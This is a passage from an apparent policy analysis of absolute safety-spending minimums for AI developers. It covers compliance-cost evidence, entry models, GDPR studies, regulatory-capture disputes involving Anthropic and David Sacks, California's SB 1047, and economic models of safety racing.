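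The bankers may have overstated their costs. The law requires tellers to check customers' identities, but a bank would probably want to know who its customers are anyway. A banker who dislikes regulation might still count a teller's whole salary as a cost of the law. This would inflate the reported costs, but it would distort the comparison between small and large banks only if small banks exaggerated more.

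Audit fees are less open to exaggeration because companies publish them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to assess their internal controls, the checks that prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. The US Government Accountability Office compared audit fees by company size in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006). Companies with a stock market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, almost nine times the 13 cents paid by companies worth more than $1 billion. That gap is much wider than the one among the banks. But the fees include the ordinary annual audit, which listed companies needed before the act, so they show that auditing is expensive for small companies but not how much of the gap the act created.

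*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) found a different pattern. It calculated the share of the wage bill that paid for regulatory work, using data on the jobs at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 and descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, rather than asking firms what compliance cost. The average share was 1.34 percent. It was fairly low at the smallest workplaces, rose with size up to about 500 employees, and then fell.

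This finding and the bank survey are more compatible than they seem. Many American laws exempt small firms, and inspectors have less reason to visit them. A workplace that has just outgrown the exemptions has to meet the full requirements with few staff to share the work. The wage data also leave out what firms pay outside lawyers and accountants, and small firms probably rely on outsiders more because they can't keep a specialist busy all year. The burden on small firms may therefore be higher than the study found.

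If an absolute minimum came with a coverage threshold, AI developers would probably show the same pattern. The smallest would be exempt, and the relative burden would be highest for the smallest developer that the rule covered. With a $20 million minimum and a threshold at a research budget of $100 million, a developer right at the threshold would have to spend 20 percent of its research budget on safety.

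Regulated firms sometimes recover part of the cost of compliance. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that well-designed rules often help innovation. He cites Porter and van der Linde, who argued that pollution laws can push firms to find improvements that offset some or all of the cost of compliance. He also cites a review which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The argument works best for rules that let firms choose how to meet a standard, because a firm that finds a cheaper way keeps the savings. Under a spending minimum, the firm would still have to spend the required amount.

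### Is the heavier burden unfair?

Supporters of an absolute minimum can reply that the public needs protection from dangerous models, whoever builds them. A model that can guide an amateur through making a deadly pathogen is just as dangerous if its developer has only 60 employees. On this view, letting a small developer spend less on safety because it has less money would be like letting a small airline skip engine inspections.

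The reply is strongest for harms that need only one malicious user and weaker for harms that grow with use. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one user in 10,000, a developer with 100 million users will mislead 10,000 people and a developer with 50,000 users will mislead five. But a small developer could release its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone could then download and run the model, so the developer's customer count would be a poor measure of how many people used it.

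Some safety work also has a minimum useful scale. The Institute for Law & AI paper sketches a bill covering models that raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 percent, compared with having only the internet. Suppose 20 percent of people succeed at a harmless stand-in task with the internet alone, and the tester wants to know whether a model raises this to 30 percent. The usual statistical formula gives about 290 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each participant costs $2,000, the study costs nearly $1.2 million. A small developer needs as many participants as a large one, because a study of 30 people would probably miss the difference.

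The required study would take 2.9 percent of a $40 million budget and 0.003 percent of a $40 billion one. This is a good argument for making every developer of a possibly dangerous model pay for the study. It does little to justify requiring $20 million, because the minimum useful scale of one test doesn't determine how many tests a particular model needs.

The main opposing argument is that a fixed amount can use up money that would have paid for better precautions. Any law would have to define safety spending, and some useful precautions would not count toward the required amount. A developer might want to delay a release by three months, train a narrower model that lacks dangerous knowledge, or move to a more secure data center. The delay would cost revenue, not research money. Under a strict definition, training the narrower model would be ordinary product work, and perhaps renting the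 more secure data center would be too.

Suppose the developer with a $40 million budget has $6 million worth of good projects that the law would count, and also wants to spend $3 million on security that the law would not count. Without the rule, it spends $9 million on both and keeps $31 million for everything else. Under the rule, it must spend another $14 million on countable projects that it thinks have little value. That leaves $20 million to cover salaries, training runs and everything else, including the security work, which the developer may then drop even though it wanted it.

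Whether this makes the world safer depends on how good the developer's judgment was. A careful developer that has already found the best projects will mostly waste the extra money, but the first few million dollars of required spending could be very valuable at a careless developer, which may have ignored obvious risks. A fixed amount requires the same spending from both. It also changes nothing at Anthropic or OpenAI, so any safety gains come from the developers that can least afford the spending.

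*Does Size Matter?* (2004), by the law professor C. Steven Bradford, analyzes the economics of exempting small businesses from regulation. Compliance has economies of scale, meaning that it costs less per unit of output at a large firm. A regulation can therefore be worth its cost for large firms but not for small ones. If so, an exemption makes sense, but exemptions have costs of their own. Someone has to determine which firms qualify, and some firms will change their size or structure to qualify.

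Bradford's reasoning supports exemptions most clearly when a small firm also does less harm. A small factory usually emits less smoke than a large one, so exempting it loses little. A small AI developer, however, may do as much harm as a large one. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and a rule requires $20 million of safety work. If the work lowers the small developer's chance of causing the accident by 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit is $10 million and the rule costs more than it is worth. If the work lowers the chance by 0.3 points, the expected benefit is $30 million and the rule is worth having. No one can currently measure a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe to within a few tenths of a percentage point, so people who disagree about AI risk can each use this calculation to support their position.

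A legislature could reduce the conflict by letting small developers share safety work. Ten developers could fund a single study of how to test models for biological risks, and each would get the results for a tenth of the price. But under a strict $20 million minimum, each developer would still have to spend $20 million. A public subsidy would help more because it would spread the cost of protecting the public among taxpayers, though they might reasonably object to paying for the safety of a private company's product.

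### Can AI make compliance cheap?

If AI systems could do most compliance work, the fixed cost of a safety duty would fall, and small developers would gain the most. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* makes this argument at length. Its two authors say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that AI progress will make some of the rules cheaper to follow.

They expect AI systems to search other models for weaknesses, run standard safety tests, and help explain how a model reaches its decisions. AI agents could also track changes in the law, file transparency reports, train employees, and write to regulators. They note that compliance staff already report large benefits from AI tools. They are more skeptical of the companies that sell such tools, which have an interest in promising a lot.

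Some costs would remain. Software agents can't guard a data center. Some tests need people, such as experts who try to talk a model into misbehaving. And if a law made developers wait six months before distributing a model's weights, automation wouldn't shorten the wait.

Legislators might impose expensive rules now because they assume AI will soon make them cheap. To avoid this, the paper proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with it. In the paper's example, a law would prohibit the unauthorized export of certain dangerous models that cost more than $10 million to train. It would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could identify these models with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent each. The system would have to be available to every regulated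 firm for no more than $10,000 per model.

Testing one model for $10,000 would take 0.025 percent of a $40 million budget. A coverage threshold based on compute or money would protect small developers by excluding them, whereas the trigger would limit the cost for every developer the law covers, so legislators could include smaller ones without overwhelming them. But AI might become dangerous before it becomes good at checking for the danger, in which case the law would take effect too late. The paper acknowledges this problem, and also that regulators would find it hard to measure how much a tool saves. If only one or two companies offered an approved tool, they could charge high prices, and small developers would lose much of the benefit.

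Automation may also shift costs from fixed to variable. OpenAI's monitoring checks text token by token, which human reviewers could never do, and its cost grows with the amount of text. A small developer that could rent a similar monitor would pay only for what it used and would not need a review team. Building one would be much harder, because it requires access to a model's internal activity and capable agents to investigate the alarms.

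None of this would lower an absolute minimum. Say a set of tests costs $3 million today and automation cuts the price to $300,000. If the law requires the tests, the burden on a developer with a $40 million budget falls from 7.5 percent of the budget to 0.75 percent. If the law instead requires $20 million of spending, the burden stays at 50 percent. The developer can run far more tests for the same money, which is useful as long as more tests are worth running. A legislature could tie the required amount to the current price of a specified set of tests, but requiring the tests would be simpler.

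## Can a fixed minimum keep new developers out?

A fixed minimum keeps a new developer out if it exceeds the profit the developer expected to make. A $20 million minimum would seldom keep a company out of the frontier AI market, where the leaders spend billions of dollars a year, but it could easily keep one out of a smaller market.

Economists often analyze entry with the Cournot model, in which firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price is *P* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total output of all firms, *a* is the price at which nobody would buy anything, and *b* is the amount by which each extra unit lowers the price. Each unit costs *c* to produce (the marginal cost), and each firm also pays a fixed cost *K* each year.

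A firm that produces *q* units earns (*P* − *c*)*q* − *K*. One more unit brings in the margin *P* − *c*, but it also lowers the price of the units the firm already sells, which costs the firm *bq*. The firm therefore expands until *P* − *c* = *bq*. If *n* identical firms all do this, each produces (*a* − *c*)/(*b*(*n* + 1)), and each earns

(*a* − *c*)²/(*b*(*n* + 1)²) − *K*.

New firms enter as long as this profit is not negative. The term (*a* − *c*)²/*b* measures the size of the market, and a monopolist would earn a quarter of it before paying *K*. Each extra competitor takes some customers from the other firms and lowers the price, so each firm's profit falls quickly as *n* grows.

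A spending minimum adds *F* to the fixed cost. The table shows the effect in two invented markets when *F* is $20 million (0.02 in billions of dollars).

| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Market size, (*a* − *c*)²/*b* | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Fixed cost, *K* | $3.9 billion | $35 million |
| Firms without the minimum | 4 | 4 |
| Profit of each firm | $100 million | $5 million |
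| Profit of each if all four stay and pay *F* | $80 million | −$15 million |
| Firms with the minimum | 4 | 3 |
| Profit of each remaining firm | $80 million | $7.5 million |

The minimum adds about 0.5 percent to the fixed cost in the large market and 57 percent in the small one. The large market could still lose a firm if profits were already small. For example, if *K* were $3.99 billion, each of the four firms would have only $10 million to spare, and one would have to leave.

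That would be unlikely, though. The large market supports exactly four firms at any fixed cost between about $2.78 billion and $4 billion, and a $20 million minimum removes one of them only if the fixed cost is within $20 million of the top of that range. In the small market, the corresponding range is about $28 million to $40 million. It is only $12 million wide, so a $20 million minimum always removes at least one firm.

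These calculations treat the whole $20 million as new spending. If each firm in the small market already spent $15 million on safety work that counted toward the minimum, it would have to add only $5 million, and all four could stay.

### What customers lose

When the fourth firm leaves the small market, the margin *P* − *c* rises by 25 percent and output falls by about 6 percent. Customers lose roughly $39 million a year in total.

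Society may still benefit overall. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) showed in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* that free entry can attract too many firms, because part of an entrant's profit comes from customers it takes from others. In the small market, three firms pay $35 million less in ordinary fixed costs than four would. If the required safety work is worth what it costs, the combined gain to customers and firms is $24 million a year larger with three firms than with four. If the safety work is worthless, the three firms waste $60 million on it and society is $36 million a year worse off.

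This result depends on all the products being the same. A fourth firm that sells the same product as the others adds little, but a new AI developer might find a cheaper way to train AI systems or serve customers whom the others neglect. The model leaves out these benefits, which are much of what people fear losing if start-ups are kept out.

It also makes entry look safer than it is. Real start-ups often spend money for years before they sell anything. If a start-up had to meet the minimum for three years before launching a product, it would need an extra $60 million. If only one start-up in ten succeeds, investors would need each success to be worth an extra $600 million, even ignoring interest, to cover the required spending at all ten. An established company with steady revenue doesn't face this problem.

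### How an incumbent can gain from a costly rule

When the fourth firm leaves the small market, each remaining firm's profit before fixed costs rises from $40 million to $62.5 million. After paying $20 million for safety, each still earns $2.5 million more than before.

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) gave a general version of this argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. In their model, a dominant firm competes with many small ones. A measure that raises everyone's costs can make the small firms produce less, which lets the dominant firm charge more. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost.

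Suppose an incumbent sells 100 million subscriptions a year and a rule costs it $20 million a year, or 20 cents per subscription. If the rule weakens rivals enough that the incumbent can raise its price by 50 cents without losing customers, it gains $30 million. If it can raise the price by only 10 cents, it loses $10 million. Salop and Scheffman point out that, unlike selling below cost to bankrupt a rival, this strategy doesn't require large losses at the start and can be profitable even if the rival stays in business.

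A fixed amount is a clumsy way to do this. It doesn't change the cost of producing another unit, so firms that stay in the market have no reason to produce less or charge more. In the large market, every firm loses $20 million. An incumbent benefits only if the minimum removes a rival or stops one from entering.

Even in the large market, raising the minimum to $110 million would make one of the four firms leave, and the other three would earn $2.24 billion each, up from $100 million. Lobbying for such a rule would be a gamble in the model because the firms are identical and nobody knows which one will leave, though real incumbents can make a much better guess.

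For an incumbent to gain, its rivals must also be unable to avoid the rule by staying below the coverage threshold or by serving the same customers from another country. Customers must have few alternatives too. If they can download a good model from an exempt developer and run it themselves, removing a small competitor won't let the incumbent raise its prices much.

An absolute minimum adds no cost for a large incumbent that already spends more than that, so the incumbent gains from any increase in price. It also has little to lose by supporting the rule, whether or not its reasons are commercial.

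### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some idea of how compliance costs affect market entry. Since May 2018, it has required companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to let people see and delete the data held about them. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

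*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

The researchers then built a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. They estimate that in the long run the GDPR reduces both app use and consumer surplus (the value users get from apps beyond what they pay) by about a third. The estimate does not include the value of better privacy, so it can't show whether the law was worth having.

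Losing a third of the apps was probably less harmful than it sounds, since many apps in a store have hardly any users. The fall in new apps is more worrying. Developers can't tell which apps will become popular, so a cost that discourages thousands of new apps will also prevent some successes. The same reasoning applies to AI start-ups if investors can't tell which ones will succeed.

The evidence on exit and entry relies heavily on timing, because the law affected most of the market at once and left no obvious group of unaffected apps to compare against. Other changes in the same period, such as Google removing apps that broke its rules, could account for part of the drop. Still, entry fell by half, and the law probably caused at least some of a drop that large.

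### Small vendors lost more websites

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studies a different market, the outside vendors that websites use to show advertisements, measure traffic and host content. Many of these vendors handle visitors' personal data. The paper tracks which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the GDPR took effect.

One week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Going from four equal firms to three would raise this sum from 0.25 to 0.33, which is about twice the measured increase in percentage terms. Most of the measured increase came from vendors that use personal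 data, and from the growing shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

By the end of 2018, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had faded, but an effect remained among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely. The short-run result supports the worry about incumbents, but the recovery suggests that small firms can win back business when a rule proves less threatening than customers feared.

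### How well this applies to AI

A frontier developer has much higher costs than a typical app developer. One or two people can build an app, and it may earn so little that a few thousand dollars of legal work wipes out the profit. That resembles the small market in the model. For a company trying to match OpenAI's research, even $20 million would be a minor expense. The app results therefore apply better to start-ups that adapt existing AI models than to companies that train the strongest ones.

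Besides imposing compliance costs, the GDPR limited how firms could use personal data, which can reduce advertising revenue. A safety spending minimum would not affect a developer's revenue, so some of the exits in the app study happened for a reason that would not apply under such a rule.

Website owners also had reason to prefer Google because they could be penalized for how their vendors handled data. Under a spending minimum, a company that buys access to an AI model would not be liable if the model's developer spent too little on safety. The company might still consider a large developer safer, but the law would give it less reason to.

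Two differences suggest a stronger effect in AI. Much of the work of GDPR compliance came at the start, while a spending minimum would cost the same $20 million every year. There are also far fewer AI developers than apps. Users can easily replace one app in a million, but losing one of five frontier developers would noticeably reduce competition.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics argue that the largest AI developers want safety rules partly because the rules would hurt smaller competitors. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

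The most prominent of these critics is David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article sympathetic to him, collects his statements. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups. In August 2026, he attacked a proposal for a body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American driver's license offices known for long lines. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was behind the proposal.

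Sacks became more specific when a draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked that October. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP that Anthropic had earlier called an acceptable starting point. Sacks wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

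The argument resumed on November 30, when Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development. He called for federal legislation based on five principles, including independently audited risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that OpenAI's leader separately called for tighter rules the same day. Both men pointed to times when their companies had voluntarily held back models.

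Sacks replied that Amodei's lobbyists were pushing for something quite different from the essay. The leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the draft's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks argued that large developers could absorb the costs more easily than the smaller ones the draft would cover. He also worried about start-ups that fine-tune (further train) an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. He said that such a start-up "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime", as quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a South Korean article that shares his suspicion of Amodei.

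His point about cost is sound but limited. At $2 an hour for a chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second, a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $5.6 million and a 10^27 FLOP run costs about $560 million. The basic audit that Brundage and colleagues priced at $300,000 to $600,000 would add 5 to 11 percent to the cost of the smaller run and about 0.1 percent or less to the cost of the larger one. A $20 million spending minimum would add more than 350 percent to the cost of the smaller run and less than 4 percent to the cost of the larger one.

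A start-up that spends $50,000 on fine-tuning would be in a much worse position if it needed a $300,000 audit. But Sacks was inferring how the draft would treat fine-tuning, as his word "presumably" shows. A law could easily make the original developer responsible instead. It could also exempt companies with little revenue, whatever models they use.

### What the companies say

Anthropic has answered the charge by pointing to exemptions for smaller developers in the laws it supports. In an October 2025 statement, Amodei cited SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had endorsed. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers.

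The point about customers is true of most start-ups, which build products on other companies' models. It is less reassuring to a start-up that trains its own models and competes with Anthropic. The exemption matters more to that start-up than Anthropic's goodwill does.

OpenAI took a similar position in *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI systems and require audits. They also wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licenses or audits of that kind.

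Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the leaked draft in a long post, much of which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its published policy ideas as a bill, and he agreed that parts of it needed work. He listed four main criticisms, none of which was about the burden on small developers. They concerned the overriding of state laws, the government's power to block models, the level of harm needed to trigger that power, and whether the draft took account of the summer's AI incidents.

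Those criticisms came mostly from people who thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety and could prevent stronger rules later. Mowshowitz suspected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

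Anthropic had some reason for that worry. In February, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon, and in June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reported. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but that limiting the government's shutdown power might make sense to someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

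Sacks and these other critics accuse Anthropic of acting in its own interest, but their complaints are hard to reconcile. Rules can keep competitors out only if complying is expensive. If the draft is as weak as Hashim believes, complying would probably cost a small developer little. The draft could still be bad policy, because overriding stricter state laws would save both Anthropic and its competitors money.

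### Who lobbies for what

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The company also spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year to promote policies that favor data centers. The totals don't show how much of the federal money went toward safety rules, or whether those rules would have burdened smaller companies.

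Other large developers have spent money on the opposite side. Meta put $65 million into politics before the 2026 midterm elections, then withdrew $25 million of it. Mowshowitz describes this as anti-regulation money. A company that expected strict safety rules to protect it from competition would have little reason to fund a campaign against them.

Some commentators want stricter AI regulation but don't want the leading companies to design it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The exemption would let competitors coordinate how fast they develop AI, which they might use to restrict competition without imposing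 new costs on start-ups.

In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei at least agrees that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also wants states to remain free in most areas to go further than federal law, and he opposes exempting companies from liability merely because they complied with federal law. A company concerned only with protecting itself would be unlikely to ask for either. But the leaked draft would have overridden some state laws, so Sacks had a point when he contrasted the essay with the lobbying.

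### California's SB 1047

The 2024 fight over SB 1047 is a useful test of the charge because large developers had to take a position on a specific bill. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

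OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener that August, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and that the federal government should handle such risks instead. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta warned that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models.

Anthropic first asked for substantial changes to the bill, including removing penalties for inadequate precautions when no harm had yet occurred. After legislators adopted many of its suggestions, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

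This record is evidence against the idea that large AI developers welcome any expensive safety rule, but weaker evidence against Sacks's narrower claim. SB 1047 exempted nearly all start-ups, so OpenAI and Google could not have used it to raise small rivals' costs much, and on Salop and Scheffman's theory we would expect the two companies to oppose it. A better test would be a costly bill that covered small developers too, because a company seeking protection from start-ups would be more likely to support it.

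Anthropic's position is harder to explain as an attack on start-ups, since the bill it came to support would have applied to Anthropic and not to them. Anthropic might have had a commercial motive, hoping the bill would raise costs at large competitors with weaker safety practices, such as Meta, but a safety law is supposed to raise costs at such companies.

Many start-up investors opposed SB 1047 despite the exemption. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, argued that the bill would harm start-ups, which depend on open models from large developers. It said Meta might stop releasing such models if it could be liable for what others did with them. An exemption spares start-ups the direct cost of a rule, but the rule can still affect them through their suppliers.

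## Does a minimum make AI safer when developers compete?

An absolute minimum directly raises safety spending only at developers that would otherwise spend less than the minimum, such as the small developer that has to add $15 million under the $20 million rule. But it can also change how many developers compete and how those that already meet the minimum behave, and these indirect effects could make AI more or less safe.

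The benefit of the small developer's extra $15 million depends on who can cause a disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) considers the case where every developer might cause one independently and the case where only the winner of the race might. Suppose the large developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and the small one has a 10 percent chance, which the extra spending cuts to 5 percent. If either can cause a disaster, the total risk falls from 10.9 to about 6 percent. If only the winner can, and the small developer has a 2 percent chance of winning, the total risk falls from 1.18 to 1.08 percent.

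A minimum that raises safety spending only at small developers is most useful against dangers that any developer's model could create, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. It would do much less to prevent loss of control over the most advanced systems, because the leading developers already spend more than $20 million on safety.

### How a weak minimum can backfire

A minimum can even lower safety when two companies work on the same product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that trains an AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one company or both. The companies then agree how to divide the revenue, the general-purpose developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist adds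 to that safety. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, revenue depends only on safety. The general-purpose developer brings safety to level *g*, and the specialist then brings it to a final level *s*. If the companies split the revenue equally and the other constants equal 1, the general-purpose developer earns *s*/2 − *g*² and the specialist earns *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)². The squared terms are the costs of safety work, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the safety level, the final level is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

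Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the current 0.5. The general-purpose developer can now do no safety work, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist takes in 0.245 and spends 0.2401, so it barely stays in business. The general-purpose developer earns 0.245, up from 0.1875, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

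A somewhat weaker minimum reduces safety more. At 0.38, the general-purpose developer still earns slightly more by doing nothing, and safety falls by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing its normal work, so the minimum has no effect.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum slightly below the unregulated safety level backfires if it applies only to the specialist, however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. The proof assumes costs like those above. In simulations where the companies also invest in performance, they found backfiring in many cases.

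One way to avoid the problem is to set the specialist's minimum at or above the unregulated level. If both companies stay in business, the product must then be at least as safe as before. The specialist may still suffer. With a minimum of 0.6, the general-purpose developer contributes only about 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist from leaving, and the specialist makes no profit.

A regulator could instead set minimums for both companies. If the general-purpose developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because the specialist moves last. Once the general-purpose developer had reached 0.5, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and earn about 0.31. The law prevents this by making the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the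 model, some pair of minimums slightly above the companies' unregulated levels always leaves both better off. They suggest this may be one reason companies ask for regulation.

These minimums are requirements on outcomes, and an absolute minimum for spending would work differently. An outcome requirement can backfire because the specialist has to make up whatever safety the general-purpose developer leaves out. If the specialist had to spend a fixed sum, it would add the same amount of safety whatever the general-purpose developer did, so that developer would gain nothing by cutting back. In the example, raising the specialist's spending from 0.0625 to 0.09 raises its contribution from 0.25 to 0.3 and the final safety level to 0.55.

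That is an advantage of a spending minimum only if the money improves safety and the specialist can afford it. A start-up that spends $50,000 on fine-tuning could not pay $20 million, so its product would disappear.

### When rivals compete on safety

Competition can make companies spend more on safety if accidents raise their costs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that sells access to an AI model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses money. An agency that prevents such accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

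Suppose two agencies offer similar services and each earns $10 million. One can cut its cost per sale by a tenth with better safety training. In one example based on Tsoy's equations, its profit rises by $3.6 million and its rival's falls by $1.3 million. The agency would therefore pay up to $3.6 million for training that adds only $2.3 million to the industry's profit. This is why Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profit.

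The AI model's supplier may invest too little in safety because the fees it negotiates don't capture the full benefit of that work. In Tsoy's analysis, minimum safety levels for the supplier or the agencies raise safety, though strict ones reduce profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy does not find that minimums backfire, and attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

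The model excludes catastrophic risks by design. An agency suffers from its chatbot's mistakes soon after they happen and can learn from them. A developer whose AI helps someone start a pandemic would suffer only a tiny part of the harm, so competition for customers gives it much less reason to prevent this.

### When the first to finish wins

Competition looks more dangerous when developers race for a prize. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) similarly assumes that teams differ in capability and that safety precautions slow them down. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival winning.

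A simple version shows why the number of teams matters. Suppose a team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and its safety level is also the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. Let Δ be the leader's capability advantage over the runner-up. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The runner-up gains from this if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the value to it of letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, that maximum is 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

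Adding teams tends to shrink the lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With *e* = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent. The equations assume that teams know one another's capabilities. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reports a finding by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that knowing more about their position in the race can lead teams to create more danger.

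*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift toward speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

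When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they also keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that a shared catastrophe does not deter racing, however large it is.

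The critical number also affects how extra resources change safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work. A spending minimum that forced firms in such a market to waste money might therefore make AGI more dangerous. The results show the direction of these effects but don't estimate their size.

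### Gan's estimates

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) quantifies the racing effects. In its model, each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Safety always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race starts with AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them.

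If the developers acted together, they would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the total danger by at least *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A developer racing against others requires a larger reduction,

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *κ* is how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The developer requires *Nr* instead of *r* because it counts only one *N*th of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term is what it would gain by taking the prize from others. In Gan's calibration, the two thresholds are 0.25 percent a month for developers acting together and 8.3 percent for one of three racing developers.

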